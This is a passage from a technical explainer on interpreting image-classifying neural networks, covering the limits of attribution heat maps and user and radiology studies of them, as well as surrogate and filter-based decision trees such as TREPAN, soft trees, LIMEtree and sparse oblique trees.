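| Flat | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With only one pixel, completeness requires its attribution to equal the output at 0.8 minus the output at 0. This difference is zero for all three networks, so the attribution does not help anyone tell them apart. Changing the output at 0 could give all three any other attribution without affecting their outputs near 0.8. Because of the second premise, the same construction works with more pixels for networks that depend on only one of them.

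Bilodeau and colleagues express the result in terms of a test that uses only the attribution to decide between two kinds of behaviour, such as "flat" and "rising". Sensitivity is how often the test detects the second kind, and specificity is how often it correctly reports the first, both for the least favourable network. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Flipping a coin achieves equality, with 0.5 for both. No use of the attribution can guarantee anything better.

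This is a worst-case result, and attributions might work better on trained networks than on the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested CNNs trained on three sets of small images. They changed individual pixels by up to 10% of their range and checked whether attributions could predict the direction of the effect, or predict whether it would be unusually large. Integrated gradients, Shapley values, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME all performed close to guessing, although the last three had done much better on some tabular datasets. However, few people use a heat map to ask about one pixel, and the experiment did not test whole regions such as a face.

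The attributions can still be true under the theorem, because they describe the whole change from the baseline. That change depends on the network's behaviour far from the image, while the user is asking about its behaviour nearby. A plain gradient can answer the user's question if it concerns a small enough change to the image.

For larger changes, the best approach is to ask a precise question and run the network on altered inputs. This escapes the theorem because the user no longer has to infer the outputs near the image from an attribution. The outputs themselves are the answer. Suppose the output can change by at most 1 when a pixel's brightness changes by 1, and the question is whether brightening the pixel by up to 0.05 can change the output by at least 0.01. Bilodeau and colleagues show that n random trials detect such an effect with a probability of at least

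1 − (1 − 2 · 0.01 / 0.05)ⁿ = 1 − 0.6ⁿ,

without ever giving a false alarm. Five trials are enough for 92%.

The number of runs needed rises steeply with the number of features. For ten pixels that can all change at once, one estimate is about 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%. Testing the effect of a single watermark takes only two runs per image, one with the watermark and one without, but the researcher still has to choose a suitable fill to replace it.

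### Whether people learn to predict the network

A heat map's results on these tests may not reflect how useful it is to people. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, measured usefulness in online experiments with 1,150 participants. Participants first studied images together with the network's predictions and heat maps. They then had to predict the network's answers for new images without seeing any maps, so they could succeed only if they had learned something general about the network. One comparison group trained without maps, and another saw maps of what tends to catch a viewer's eye, which contain no information about the network.

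In the first of three tasks, a network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a network classified leaves that are hard for non-experts to tell apart. The third used ImageNet photographs, half of which the network had misclassified. The table shows participants' accuracy relative to that of people who trained without maps, so 1 means the maps gave no benefit.

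| Maps shown in training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Heat maps clearly helped when the network used the wrong part of the picture. By the last of three sessions, people who had trained with Grad-CAM predicted the husky network's output correctly 84% of the time, compared with 63% for those without maps. The benefit was smaller on leaves, and no method helped on ImageNet.

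A likely reason is that a heat map shows which part of a picture affected the network's output but not which feature of that part mattered. "It uses the snow" is a complete rule that a person can apply to the next picture. But if the map highlights the animal in both correct and incorrect predictions, the person learns very little. Colin and colleagues found that none of the faithfulness measures they tried predicted which methods would help people. Measures of how complex a map is, or how hard it is to tell what it highlights, were better at predicting when heat maps would fail to help.

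### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The husky task is close to ideal for heat maps, because the shortcut is visible and separate from the animal. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied a harder case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added artefacts to training images and confirmed that the resulting networks relied on them. They then tested whether explanations would reveal the artefact to someone who did not know what to look for. Besides heat maps, they tested concept-based explanations and a method that finds the training images most relevant to a prediction.

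None of the three types was effective. Artefacts such as a blurred background were especially hard to detect, which makes sense because blur is not an object that a map can outline. Heat maps also appeared to show that a network relied on an artefact when it did not. Someone who sees such a map may retrain a network that had nothing wrong with it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disagrees in part. It proposes another way to measure how well explanations detect unknown shortcuts, and concludes that some explanations may be effective. But even if a program can find a trace of the shortcut in the maps, a person may not notice it or know what it means. The safest use of a heat map is to suggest a possible shortcut, which the user then tests by changing the image and running the network again.

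### Heat maps and radiologists

Medical researchers often judge heat maps by comparing them with an expert's markings. The most detailed study of this kind is *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021). Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of findings on chest X-rays, and their outlines served as the correct answers. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings to provide a human benchmark. Saporta and colleagues then tested seven heat map methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, LRP and occlusion. They measured intersection over union and hit rate, which is how often the most important point on the heat map lies inside the correct outline.

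Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its overlap with the correct outlines was on average 27% lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29% lower. The gap was largest for lung lesions, where its overlap was 76% lower. Grad-CAM did worst on small findings and those with complicated shapes, as one would expect from its coarse grid. Its overlap was higher than the radiologists' for two findings, atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid). The comparison included only images in which the network had correctly detected the finding, so misdiagnoses do not explain the gap.

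Other medical studies reached similar conclusions. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* describes one by Arun and colleagues, who tested eight methods on X-rays for pneumonia and pneumothorax (air around the lung) and urged caution.

These results are a good reason not to use a heat map to locate a lesion. They are much weaker evidence about whether the map describes the network. The networks were very good at detecting support devices such as tubes and wires, scoring 0.969 where 0.5 is guessing. Yet the point Grad-CAM marked as most important was on the device only 36% of the time. The map may have been wrong, or the network may have recognised these patients by something other than the device. Saporta and colleagues say it is difficult to know whether the network or the method is at fault.

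Overlap with human markings measures plausibility, or how well an explanation matches what a person would expect. Suppose one network scores dog photographs by the full three-region formula and another by the grass alone, with a score of 5c. A person asked to mark the dog would outline the face and tail both times. A faithful map of the second network highlights only the grass, so it doesn't overlap the outline at all. A program that draws a box around every dog would get a high score without using any information about the network. Plausibility is therefore least reliable as a measure of fidelity when a network relies on a shortcut, which is when a faithful explanation is most valuable.

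Newer benchmarks still use this kind of comparison. *Saliency-Bench*, for example, evaluates maps partly by whether they align the model's reasoning with a person's. A low score is worth investigating, but only an experiment on the network can determine the cause. For the support devices, the experiment would be to edit the tube or wire out of the X-ray and check whether the network still reports one.

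## Decision trees that imitate a network from its outputs

A heat map covers one image, so anyone who wants a general rule has to infer it from many maps, as the participants in Colin and colleagues' experiments had to. A surrogate decision tree provides such a rule directly. Each inner node contains a yes/no question about the input, each answer leads to another node, and each leaf gives a class.

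The basic recipe takes four steps and needs only the network's outputs:

1. Collect a set of inputs. Their true labels are not necessary.
2. Run the network on them and record the class it gives each one.
3. Fit a tree to these classes with an ordinary tree-learning algorithm.
4. Measure fidelity on inputs that played no part in the fitting.

Standard algorithms such as CART and C4.5 build a tree greedily, trying every available split at the root, keeping the one that separates the classes best, and repeating this in each branch. The only change needed to imitate a network is to replace the true labels with the network's predictions. The tree should then reproduce the network's mistakes as well, such as classifying a wolf as a husky.

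In the three-region example, call an image positive if its score is at least 4. Six of the eight masked images are positive. With the face visible, all four images are positive, and with the face masked, two of four are. The tail gives the same split. The grass is useless as a first question, since three of four images are positive whether it is visible or not. A greedy algorithm therefore starts with the face or the tail:

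```
Is the face (A) visible?
  yes: positive
  no:  Is the tail (B) visible?
         yes: positive
         no:  negative
```

This tree agrees with the network on all eight images and shows the rule "face or tail" directly. The linear fit 1 + 2a + 2b + c also sorts all eight correctly with a cut-off of 2.5. A larger tree can reproduce the exact scores, but no linear model can. A tree that starts with the tail is equally faithful, so the order of the questions is not evidence about the network. The tree also depends on the user's choice of threshold. If "positive" meant a score of 5, the tree would also need a question about the grass.

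### TREPAN

Greedy algorithms run short of data as the tree grows, because each question divides the examples that reach it. After ten even splits, 1,000 examples leave about one per node. But when the labels come from a network, the supply is unlimited. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, built an algorithm around this fact. They called it TREPAN, which also stands for "trees parroting networks", according to Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*. The network acts as an oracle that classifies any input the algorithm generates:

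1. Label the training examples with the network's answers.
2. Pick the unfinished leaf with the largest value of reach × (1 − fidelity). Reach is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network.
3. If fewer than 1,000 training examples have arrived there, generate more inputs that satisfy every condition on the path, and have the network classify them.
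4. Choose a question and split the leaf.
5. Close each new leaf that contains almost only one class.
6. Stop when no unfinished leaf remains, or when the tree has 15 inner nodes.

Craven and Shavlik's experiments used the settings of 1,000 and 15. The product in step 2 is the share of all inputs that the tree gets wrong at that leaf. A leaf that receives 40% of the inputs with a fidelity of 95% accounts for 2 percentage points of error, and one that receives 10% with a fidelity of 70% accounts for 3, so TREPAN splits the second leaf first. Because of this best-first order, a user who wants a smaller tree can lower the size limit and, by this estimate, lose as little fidelity as possible.

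The original version generates inputs by drawing each feature separately from its distribution in the training data. The resulting combinations can be unrealistic, such as a patient with one person's age and another's blood pressure. The version in Craven's thesis builds a new model of the data at each node from the inputs that reach it.

Unlike most trees, TREPAN's can also use m-of-n questions, which test whether at least m of n conditions hold. The search for a question starts with the best single condition and adds others one at a time, either keeping m the same or raising it by one, as long as the split improves. In the three-region example, the search would start with "face visible" and add "tail visible", giving the question "at least 1 of {face visible, tail visible}". This single question replaces the whole tree above and removes the arbitrary choice of whether to start with the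 face or the tail.

Before closing a leaf, TREPAN generates inputs until it can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the inputs reaching the leaf belong to one class. If the network assigns every input to the same class, about 60 inputs are enough, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just below 0.05.

Craven and Shavlik tested the method on four tasks. The C4.5 trees in the table learned from the true labels, without a network.

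| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The TREPAN trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on every task, and the difference was significant on all but the promoters. They were also small, averaging 9 to 12 inner nodes, compared with 155 for C4.5 on protein-coding DNA. Node counts somewhat understate the complexity of TREPAN's trees, since an m-of-n question takes longer to read than a single condition. TREPAN's promoter trees contained about twice as many conditions as C4.5's.

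On the promoters (stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins), the tree agreed with the network less often than with the true labels. The task has two classes, so when the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right. They disagree on 14.3% of the examples, and the network is 3 percentage points more accurate, so the network alone is right on about 8.7% of the examples and the tree alone on about 5.7%. Since the network is wrong on 9.4%, the tree reproduces 40% of its mistakes and is of little use for finding out why the network makes the rest. For heart disease, the same calculation shows that the tree reproduces 90% of the network's mistakes.

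The tasks did not involve images and had between 13 and 64 features, and the networks had at most one hidden layer, with no more than 40 units. Craven's thesis adds networks for harder problems, predicting exchange rates and controlling elevators, but these are still far simpler than a CNN with 150,000 inputs.

### Why single pixels make poor questions

TREPAN could run on a CNN without modification, but its tests would be on individual pixels, which are a bad match for what a filter computes. Suppose a network's output depends on whether one pixel is brighter than its left neighbour, which is roughly what the stripe filter detects. A filter can test this with one weighted sum. If brightness has 256 levels, a tree that compares one pixel at a time with a threshold needs at least 511 leaves to be correct for every pair of values.

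Each leaf covers a range of values for the left pixel and a range for the right one. Writing the left pixel first, a leaf that covers both (10, 10) and (20, 20) also covers (10, 20), where the right pixel is brighter. The 256 pairs of equal values therefore need 256 separate leaves. By the same argument, the 255 pairs in which the right pixel is exactly one level brighter need another 255 leaves.

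A CNN slides the same filter over the whole image, whereas a tree that detects an edge at one position has to repeat the work at every other position. If a dog in the image moves a few pixels to the left, a split that tested a pixel on its ear may now test a pixel of sky. Generating extra inputs to train the tree would not help much, because sampling each pixel independently produces coloured noise, and a tree that matches the network on noise may be useless on photographs.

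### Soft trees with whole-image filters

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, gave each inner node a learned filter as large as the whole image. The filter at node i has weights wᵢ and a bias bᵢ, and an image x takes the right branch with probability

pᵢ(x) = σ(β(x · wᵢ + bᵢ)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ).

The larger β is, the closer each node's decision comes to a plain yes or no. The tree is called soft because every image goes down both branches, each with some probability. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives P_ℓ(x), the probability that image x reaches leaf ℓ. Each leaf holds class probabilities Q_ℓₖ that are the same for every image.

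Because everything is smooth, gradient descent can train all the filters and leaves together instead of choosing one question at a time. With Tₖ as the target probability of class k, the loss for one image is

L(x) = −Σ_ℓ P_ℓ(x) Σₖ Tₖ log Q_ℓₖ.

The formula printed in the paper has a second logarithm around the outer sum, which must be a mistake, since the sum is never positive and so has no real logarithm. A tree with one filter and two leaves shows how the loss works. The right leaf gives the digit 3 a probability of 0.9, and the left leaf gives it 0.2. If an image of a 3 goes right with probability 0.8, the loss is 0.8 · 0.105 + 0.2 · 1.609 = 0.41. Raising that probability to 0.95 lowers the loss to 0.18, so training adjusts the filter to send more 3s to the right.

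During training, some nodes tended to get stuck sending almost every image down the same branch. Frosst and Hinton added a penalty for using the two branches unevenly, and halved its strength at each level down because an even split makes less sense near the leaves.

In distillation, a general technique for training one model on another's outputs, the target Tₖ contains the probabilities that the network assigns to all the classes. These are more informative than a label because they can show, for example, that a particular 3 looks somewhat like an 8. Frosst and Hinton used a mixture of the network's probabilities and the true labels as targets.

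The method explains a prediction by following only the most probable path through the tree, which uses 8 of the 255 filters in a tree of depth 8. Averaging over all the leaves is slightly more accurate, but then every filter contributes to the answer. Some filters are easy to interpret. In a smaller tree trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, one filter separated 3s from 8s by checking the two gaps that have to close to turn a 3 into an 8.

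On MNIST, a CNN with two convolutional layers was 99.21% accurate. A soft tree of depth 8 reached 94.45% when trained on the true labels and 96.76% when distilled from the CNN. Frosst and Hinton do not report the distilled tree's fidelity to the CNN, but the accuracies confine it to a narrow range. If all the figures refer to MNIST's standard test set of 10,000 images, the CNN is wrong on 79 images and the distilled tree on 324, so they disagree on between 245 and 403 images and fidelity is between 95.97% and 97.55%.

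- Agreement is lowest if the two models never make a mistake on the same image. They then disagree on 79 + 324 = 403 images and agree on 95.97%.
- Agreement is highest if all 79 of the CNN's mistakes are among the tree's 324, with the same wrong digit each time. They then disagree on only 324 − 79 = 245 images and agree on 97.55%.

For the tree trained on true labels, which is wrong on 555 images, the same reasoning gives a range from 93.66% to 95.24%. The two ranges do not overlap, so distillation must have made the tree more faithful as well as more accurate. But given these figures, the tree could repeat all of the CNN's 79 mistakes or none of them.

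Frosst and Hinton wanted to replace the network rather than describe it. They write that the tree mimics the network's outputs but works "in a completely different way". For that purpose, it is right to measure the tree by its accuracy and to train it partly on true labels, although those labels pull it away from the network wherever the network is wrong. The accuracy gap between tree and network can also be much larger than on MNIST. On a table of measurements of printed letters, a distilled tree reached 81.0%, while the ensemble of networks it was distilled from reached 95.9%. If both were tested on the same letters, they can agree on at most 85.1% of them.

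The filters are also limited on photographs because they do not slide across the image. MNIST digits are centred and similar in size, so the gaps in a 3 are always in nearly the same place. A dog can be anywhere in a photograph, so the tree would need a different filter for each position.

### Local trees over image regions

A tree is easier to understand when its splits test whether one of LIME's image regions, such as a face, is visible. Sokol and Flach use these regions in LIMEtree, which replaces LIME's linear model with a regression tree. The tree predicts the probabilities of several classes at once, whereas LIME fits a separate linear model for each class.

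In one example, the network classifies a photograph of a dog with a tennis ball as "tennis ball" with 99% probability. A tree of depth two first tests whether the region with the ball is visible. If it is, "tennis ball" remains the top class. If not, the tree tests whether the dog's face is visible, and the result decides between "golden retriever" and "Labrador retriever". When the ball is hidden and the face is visible, the leaf gives the two breeds almost equal probability, but the network gives "golden retriever" 97% when only the ball is hidden. They differ because the leaf averages over many masked images, most of which have other regions missing too.

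Sokol and Flach therefore offer a second version, which replaces each leaf's average with the network's output for the least masked image that reaches the leaf. The effect is easy to calculate for the three-region example, using a tree that asks about the face and then the tail:

| Leaf | Scores that reach it | Average | Score of least masked image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face visible | 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4.5 | 5 |
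| Face masked, tail visible | 4, 5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Both masked | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

With the averages, every prediction is off by 0.5, and R² is 1 − 2/26 = 0.92, compared with 0.69 for the best linear model. With the replaced values, the tree is exact for the three images that define its leaves, including the original, but R² over all eight falls to 0.85. Users have to choose between accuracy on these three images and overall fit. If every branch ends with an additional question about the grass, the tree has six leaves and an R² of 1.

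On real networks, Sokol and Flach measured fidelity with a loss, which is the weighted average of the squared difference between the surrogate's probability and the network's. The table gives this loss for the class to which the network gave the highest probability. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of very small photographs.

| Dataset | LIME | Tree with limited depth | Complete tree |
|---|---|---|---|
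| ImageNet | 0.037 | 0.006 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.073 | 0.022 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.033 | 0.006 | 0 |

The typical error on ImageNet, found by taking square roots, falls from about 19 percentage points to 8. This drop confirms that regions interact in ways that LIME's additive model misses.

The zeros in the last column are less impressive because a complete tree has one leaf for every possible masked image, which makes it a table of the network's answers. With 10 regions it has 1,024 leaves, and with LIME's usual 60 or more it would be too large to compute. Sokol and Flach rightly reply that a program can extract short answers from a large tree, such as the smallest set of regions whose removal changes the class, but the program could get the same answers by running the network on the masked images.

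They also report that trees beat LIME at two thirds of its complexity, but this result depends on measuring a tree by its depth and LIME by its number of coefficients. For 12 regions, two thirds of the full depth is 8, which allows a tree up to 256 leaves, while LIME has 12 coefficients.

In a pilot study, eight people, most of whom had a background in machine learning, had to say how the presence of one object, such as a cat, affected the network's confidence in another, such as a dog. They answered 25% more questions correctly with the tree than with LIME, but all of them rated LIME as easy or very easy to use and the tree as difficult or very difficult.

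### Every ReLU network is already a tree

All of these trees approximate the network, except for complete trees over a few regions. In 2022, Aytekin argued that an exact tree always exists, because every ReLU network can be rewritten as one. The argument follows from the fact that such a network is linear once it is settled which ReLUs are on:

1. Each ReLU in the first layer is on if a certain weighted sum of the pixels is positive. That is a yes/no question about the image.
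2. Once those questions have answers, the input of each ReLU in the second layer is also a weighted sum of the pixels, so it gives another yes/no question. Its weights depend on the earlier answers and therefore differ from branch to branch.
3. After the last ReLU, the class scores are a linear formula in the pixels. This formula is the leaf.

The exact tree of the three-region network tests only whether a + b is greater than 1. The score is 4 + c if it is and 4a + 4b + c if it is not. Unlike the earlier tree, this one gives the right score even when regions are partly faded.

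For a real CNN, the exact tree is no easier to understand than the network. A single layer with 64 filters that keeps the full size of a 224×224 image has about 3.2 million ReLUs (224 × 224 × 64). Every path through that layer has one question per ReLU, so there could be up to 2 to the power of 3.2 million branches, a number with almost a million digits. Many combinations of answers are impossible, but even a tiny fraction of that number would be too many to read.

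Following a single image to its leaf does not help either. The leaf's formula has one coefficient for each of the image's 150,528 colour values, and these coefficients are the gradient of the class score, which is what the simplest heat map shows.

The tree is also much larger than the network, because the network stores each filter once, while the tree repeats it at every position and in every branch. A small network can determine whether an odd number of n black-and-white pixels are bright, but a tree that tests one pixel at a time has to check every pixel on every path, which takes 2ⁿ leaves. *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) proves a related result for graph networks, which apply the same computation repeatedly to the nodes of a graph. Repeating one simple decision tree in this way for a fixed number of rounds can produce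 a function that a computer evaluates quickly but no tree of manageable (polynomial) size can represent.

### Searching for the best tree

If an exact tree is too large, one can look for the most faithful tree of a given size, but greedy algorithms are not guaranteed to find it. Suppose a network classifies an image as positive when exactly one of features A and B is visible, and feature C is irrelevant. Splitting on any one feature leaves the classes evenly mixed, so a greedy algorithm may split on C first. The tree then needs three levels to match the network, although two are enough if it splits only on A and B.

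Optimal tree methods search over all trees up to a given depth and prove that none is better than the one they return. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) surveys these methods. One approach writes the choice of questions and leaf classes as an integer program that maximises the number of correctly classified examples. Another solves the subtrees separately, stores the results for reuse, and discards any branch that provably cannot beat the best tree so far. Several studies found that optimal trees were a few percentage points more accurate than greedy ones on ordinary labelled data. Vidal and Ferry point out that the same solvers would work for surrogates if the network's outputs replaced the true labels. The solver would then maximise fidelity to the network, and the user could add requirements such as a maximum depth.

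A proof of optimality would apply only to the inputs used to fit the tree, however, and a tree that matches the original model on those inputs can still differ from it on new ones. Some methods avoid this by requiring the tree to match the model on every possible input. For random forests and other tree ensembles, Vidal and Ferry describe "born-again" trees, each of which is the smallest single tree that always gives the same answer as the ensemble. Finding such a tree is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Even checking whether a given tree matches an ensemble everywhere is NP-hard. One compromise is to require a match only on plausible inputs, such as those in regions that contain data.

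The solvers' running time can grow steeply with the number of features, so a few dozen image regions are a far more realistic input than 150,000 colour values. Hybrid methods help by optimising the top levels of the tree exactly and filling in the rest greedily. But an exact comparison of two pixels still requires 511 leaves, whichever solver is used. For a global tree, better tests at the nodes probably matter more than a better search, and the network's own filters are an obvious source of such tests.

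## Decision trees built on a network's own filters

A decision tree that splits on filter activations can be much smaller than one that splits on pixels, because the filters already compute the comparisons between pixels. *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov, 2021) compares two trees trained with the same algorithm on MNIST's handwritten digits. The tree on raw pixels has 75 nodes and an error of 5.69%, while the tree on activations of LeNet5, a small CNN, has 27 nodes and an error of 1.67%.

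The shorter tree explains less of the network. It shows how the last layers combine the activations, but not how the convolutional layers (13 in VGG-16) compute them. A node that tests filter 212 means little to someone who doesn't know what that filter detects. The method is also model-specific.

### Tying each filter to one part

Many filters are polysemantic, so a single filter may respond to both the head and the leg of a cat. In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) changed the training so that each filter in the top convolutional layers responds to one part of one kind of object, without needing part labels. They added a loss that compares each filter's n×n feature map with n² + 1 templates. The first n² each have a single peak at a different position, and the last represents a map with no activity.

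At a distance of d horizontal and vertical steps from the peak, a template has the value τ · max(1 − 4d/n, −1), where τ is a small constant. The empty template is −τ everywhere. With n = 4 and τ = 1, the template for a peak in the second row and second column is:

```
-1  0 -1 -1
 0  1  0 -1
-1  0 -1 -1
-1 -1 -1 -1
```

The fit between a feature map and a template is the sum of their products at each position. A map whose only activation is a 4 at the template's peak has a fit of 4. A map with a 2 at the peak and another 2 in the bottom right corner has a fit of 2 − 2 = 0, and no other single-peak template fits it better.

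The probability p(x | T) of a feature map x under template T is proportional to the exponential of the fit. The loss for the filter is then

−Σ p(T) Σ p(x | T) log [p(x | T) / p(x)],

where the first sum is over the templates and the second over the feature maps of the training images. This is the negative of the mutual information between maps and templates, which is high when a map leaves little doubt about which template it matches. Training therefore pushes the filter to show clearly whether its kind of object is present and, if so, where the part is. The network also multiplies each map by the template centred on its strongest activation and sets negative values to zero, which removes stray activity elsewhere.

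The loss assumes that each image contains one object and that different categories share no parts, so a dog's eye and a cat's eye need separate filters. It also treats any pattern that repeats across an object as texture. The part a filter learns to detect may not have a name. In *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) mention filters that cover only a piece of a part, or the place where two parts join.

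### Merging images with similar reasons

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, built a tree on top of such a network. They start by writing the class score of each image as a linear formula in the activations of the top convolutional layer. This is possible because dense layers with ReLUs are linear near any given image. To get one term per filter instead of one per position, they use the approximation

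y ≈ Σ g_d x_d + b,

where y is the class score, x_d is the total activation of filter d, g_d is the average gradient of the score over that filter's map, and b is a constant. (They also rescale both quantities, which does not change their product.) The product g_d x_d is the filter's contribution. It equals the filter's Grad-CAM weight times its total activation. Averaging loses some accuracy if the gradient varies across the map, and Zhang and colleagues justify it by the single peak that the filter loss encourages.

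The list of gradients g serves as the network's reason for its score on that image. The tree groups images with similar reasons:

1. Give every training image of the category its own node, holding its own formula, and attach all the nodes to the root.
2. For a pair of nodes directly below the root, find the direction closest on average to the gradients of all their images. Then choose which filters to keep so that the shared formula predicts the network's scores well with few filters.
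3. Do this for all pairs, and merge the pair that most improves the tree's objective relative to the number of images involved. The objective rewards high scores for the category's images compared with other images, and penalises the number of nodes below the root.
4. Put the merged node below the root, with the original pair as its children.
5. Repeat until no merge improves the objective.

In the three-region example, suppose three filters detect the face, tail and grass, with activations a, b and c. When a + b is above 1, the gradients are (0, 0, 1) and the constant is 4. When the dog is so faint that a + b is below 1, the gradients are (4, 4, 1) and the constant is 0. Photographs within each group share the same formula, so merging them loses no accuracy, but merging the two groups produces a formula that fits neither. A tree with one node for each group would describe the network exactly.

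That tree would still be misleading about the complete photograph. Its node attributes 1 point to the grass, 0 to the dog and the other 4 to the constant. This error comes from the gradient, and merging cannot correct it.

To explain a new image, a program runs the network, computes g, and starts at the root. At each step it moves to the child whose weights have the highest cosine similarity to g. The reasons are short and general near the root and become more specific further down. Each node on the path assigns a contribution to every filter it keeps. A person labels each filter with a part such as "head", and the head's contribution is the sum of the contributions of all the head filters.

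This tree has formulas at its nodes, where an ordinary decision tree has questions. Choosing a branch requires the network's gradient, so the tree cannot run without the network. Zhang and Zhu (2018) state in *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* that the tree's purpose is to explain predictions, not to classify.

### Right answers for different reasons

Zhang and colleagues tested how well the formulas at each level of the tree match the network. One test measures how accurately the formulas classify images. Another compares the formulas' filter contributions with those from the network's gradients, by dividing the smaller value by the larger. A score of 1 means the contributions are identical, and a filter scores 0 if the tree omits it or gets the sign of its contribution wrong.

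The table shows results for VGG-16. CUB200 contains 11,800 photographs of 200 bird species, which the study treats as one category, "bird". The ILSVRC animal-part figures are averages over 30 kinds of animal.

| Level of the tree | CUB200 accuracy | CUB200 match | ILSVRC accuracy | ILSVRC match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network itself | 96.5% | | 96.7% | |
| Layer 2 | 91.5% | 0.21 | 94.4% | 0.23 |
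| Layer 10 | 88.3% | 0.28 | 88.7% | 0.36 |
| Layer 100 | 88.9% | 0.37 | 88.7% | 0.65 |
| Leaves | 85.3% | 1.00 | 87.8% | 1.00 |

On CUB200, the second layer has only five nodes on average. The task has two classes, so if both accuracies refer to the same images, the tree and the network agree on 88% to 95% of them. Yet their contributions match at only 0.21. Some of the mismatch is deliberate, because each node omits filters with insignificant contributions. However, the match is still only 0.37 at layer 100, which has about 430 nodes, so someone who reads the contributions at either layer as the network's own reasons will often be wrong.

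The ILSVRC trees start from almost the same match and reach 0.65 at layer 100 with a similar number of nodes, probably because one kind of animal varies less than 200 species of bird, so the same number of formulas covers it better. The match also depends on the network. With AlexNet on CUB200, it was already 0.47 at the second layer.

Further down the tree, the match improves but accuracy mostly falls. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to building the tree only from images of the category, which means the specific formulas are not trained to reject anything else. The match is necessarily perfect at the leaves because each leaf is one image's own formula.

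They also checked the contributions of whole parts by removing each part's filters and measuring the change in the score. For birds, the average error at the second layer was 1.3% of the average score, and the largest was 2.8%, for the breast. These figures look much better than those for the filter matches, partly because errors in individual filters can cancel within a part. The printed formula also averages signed differences, which would let errors cancel across images.

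All of these results concern modified networks. Zhang and colleagues replaced the top convolutional layer, added another, reset the dense layers and retrained the network to separate one category from random images. Explaining an existing network with 1,000 classes would first require modifying and retraining it in this way, and the explanation would apply to the new network rather than the original. The filter loss is also incompatible with ResNet, whose skip connections can leave patterns from several filters in a single feature map.

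### Sparse oblique trees in place of the dense layers

Hada and colleagues leave the network as it is and train an ordinary classifying tree on its last convolutional activations. The tree then does the job of the dense layers. If z is the list of activations, a node sends the image right if

w · z + b ≥ 0

and left otherwise. Such a tree is called oblique because a split can combine many activations, whereas a CART tree tests one at a time. It is sparse because most of the weights in w are zero. The soft trees of Frosst and Hinton also use weighted sums, but of pixels.

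The training algorithm, Tree Alternating Optimization (TAO), minimises the classification loss plus λ times the sum of the absolute weights. A larger λ gives fewer non-zero weights and often a smaller tree. TAO improves a whole tree repeatedly instead of growing it from the root:

1. Start with a complete tree of fixed depth and random weights.
2. Give each leaf the most common class among the training images that reach it.
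3. At each inner node, starting with the deepest, check which child would lead each image to the better answer if the rest of the tree stayed the same. Then fit a sparse logistic regression that sends images to their better child.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically about 40 times.
5. Remove nodes whose weights have all become zero, since they send every image the same way.

Suppose the left child of a node currently leads to "husky" and the right child to "wolf". Images of huskies then count as "left" in step 3 and images of wolves as "right". An image of a lion is misclassified either way, so it doesn't affect the split. Finding the best split is NP-hard even for one node, so the logistic regression only approximates it, and the resulting tree is not guaranteed to be the best.

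The main test used a VGG-16 fine-tuned on 16 ImageNet classes, with images of 64×64 pixels. The network's last convolutional layer has 8,192 activations, from 512 filters at 16 positions each.

| Classifier on the activations | Test error | Nodes | Activations used |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's dense layers | 6.79% | | 8,192 |
| Sparse oblique tree, λ = 1 | 7.90% | 39 | 1,366 |
| Sparse oblique tree, λ = 33 | 9.56% | 31 | 408 |
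| CART tree | 21.2% | 1,381 | 619 |

CART used the same activations, so a short tree requires both good features and splits that can combine them.

Given these error rates, the λ = 1 tree could agree with the network on between 85.3% and 98.9% of the test images. Hada and colleagues' table comparing the two models' predictions is almost perfectly diagonal, which suggests that agreement is near the top of this range. They trained the tree on the true labels, but these nearly match the network's own predictions, since the network misclassifies only 0.2% of its training images.

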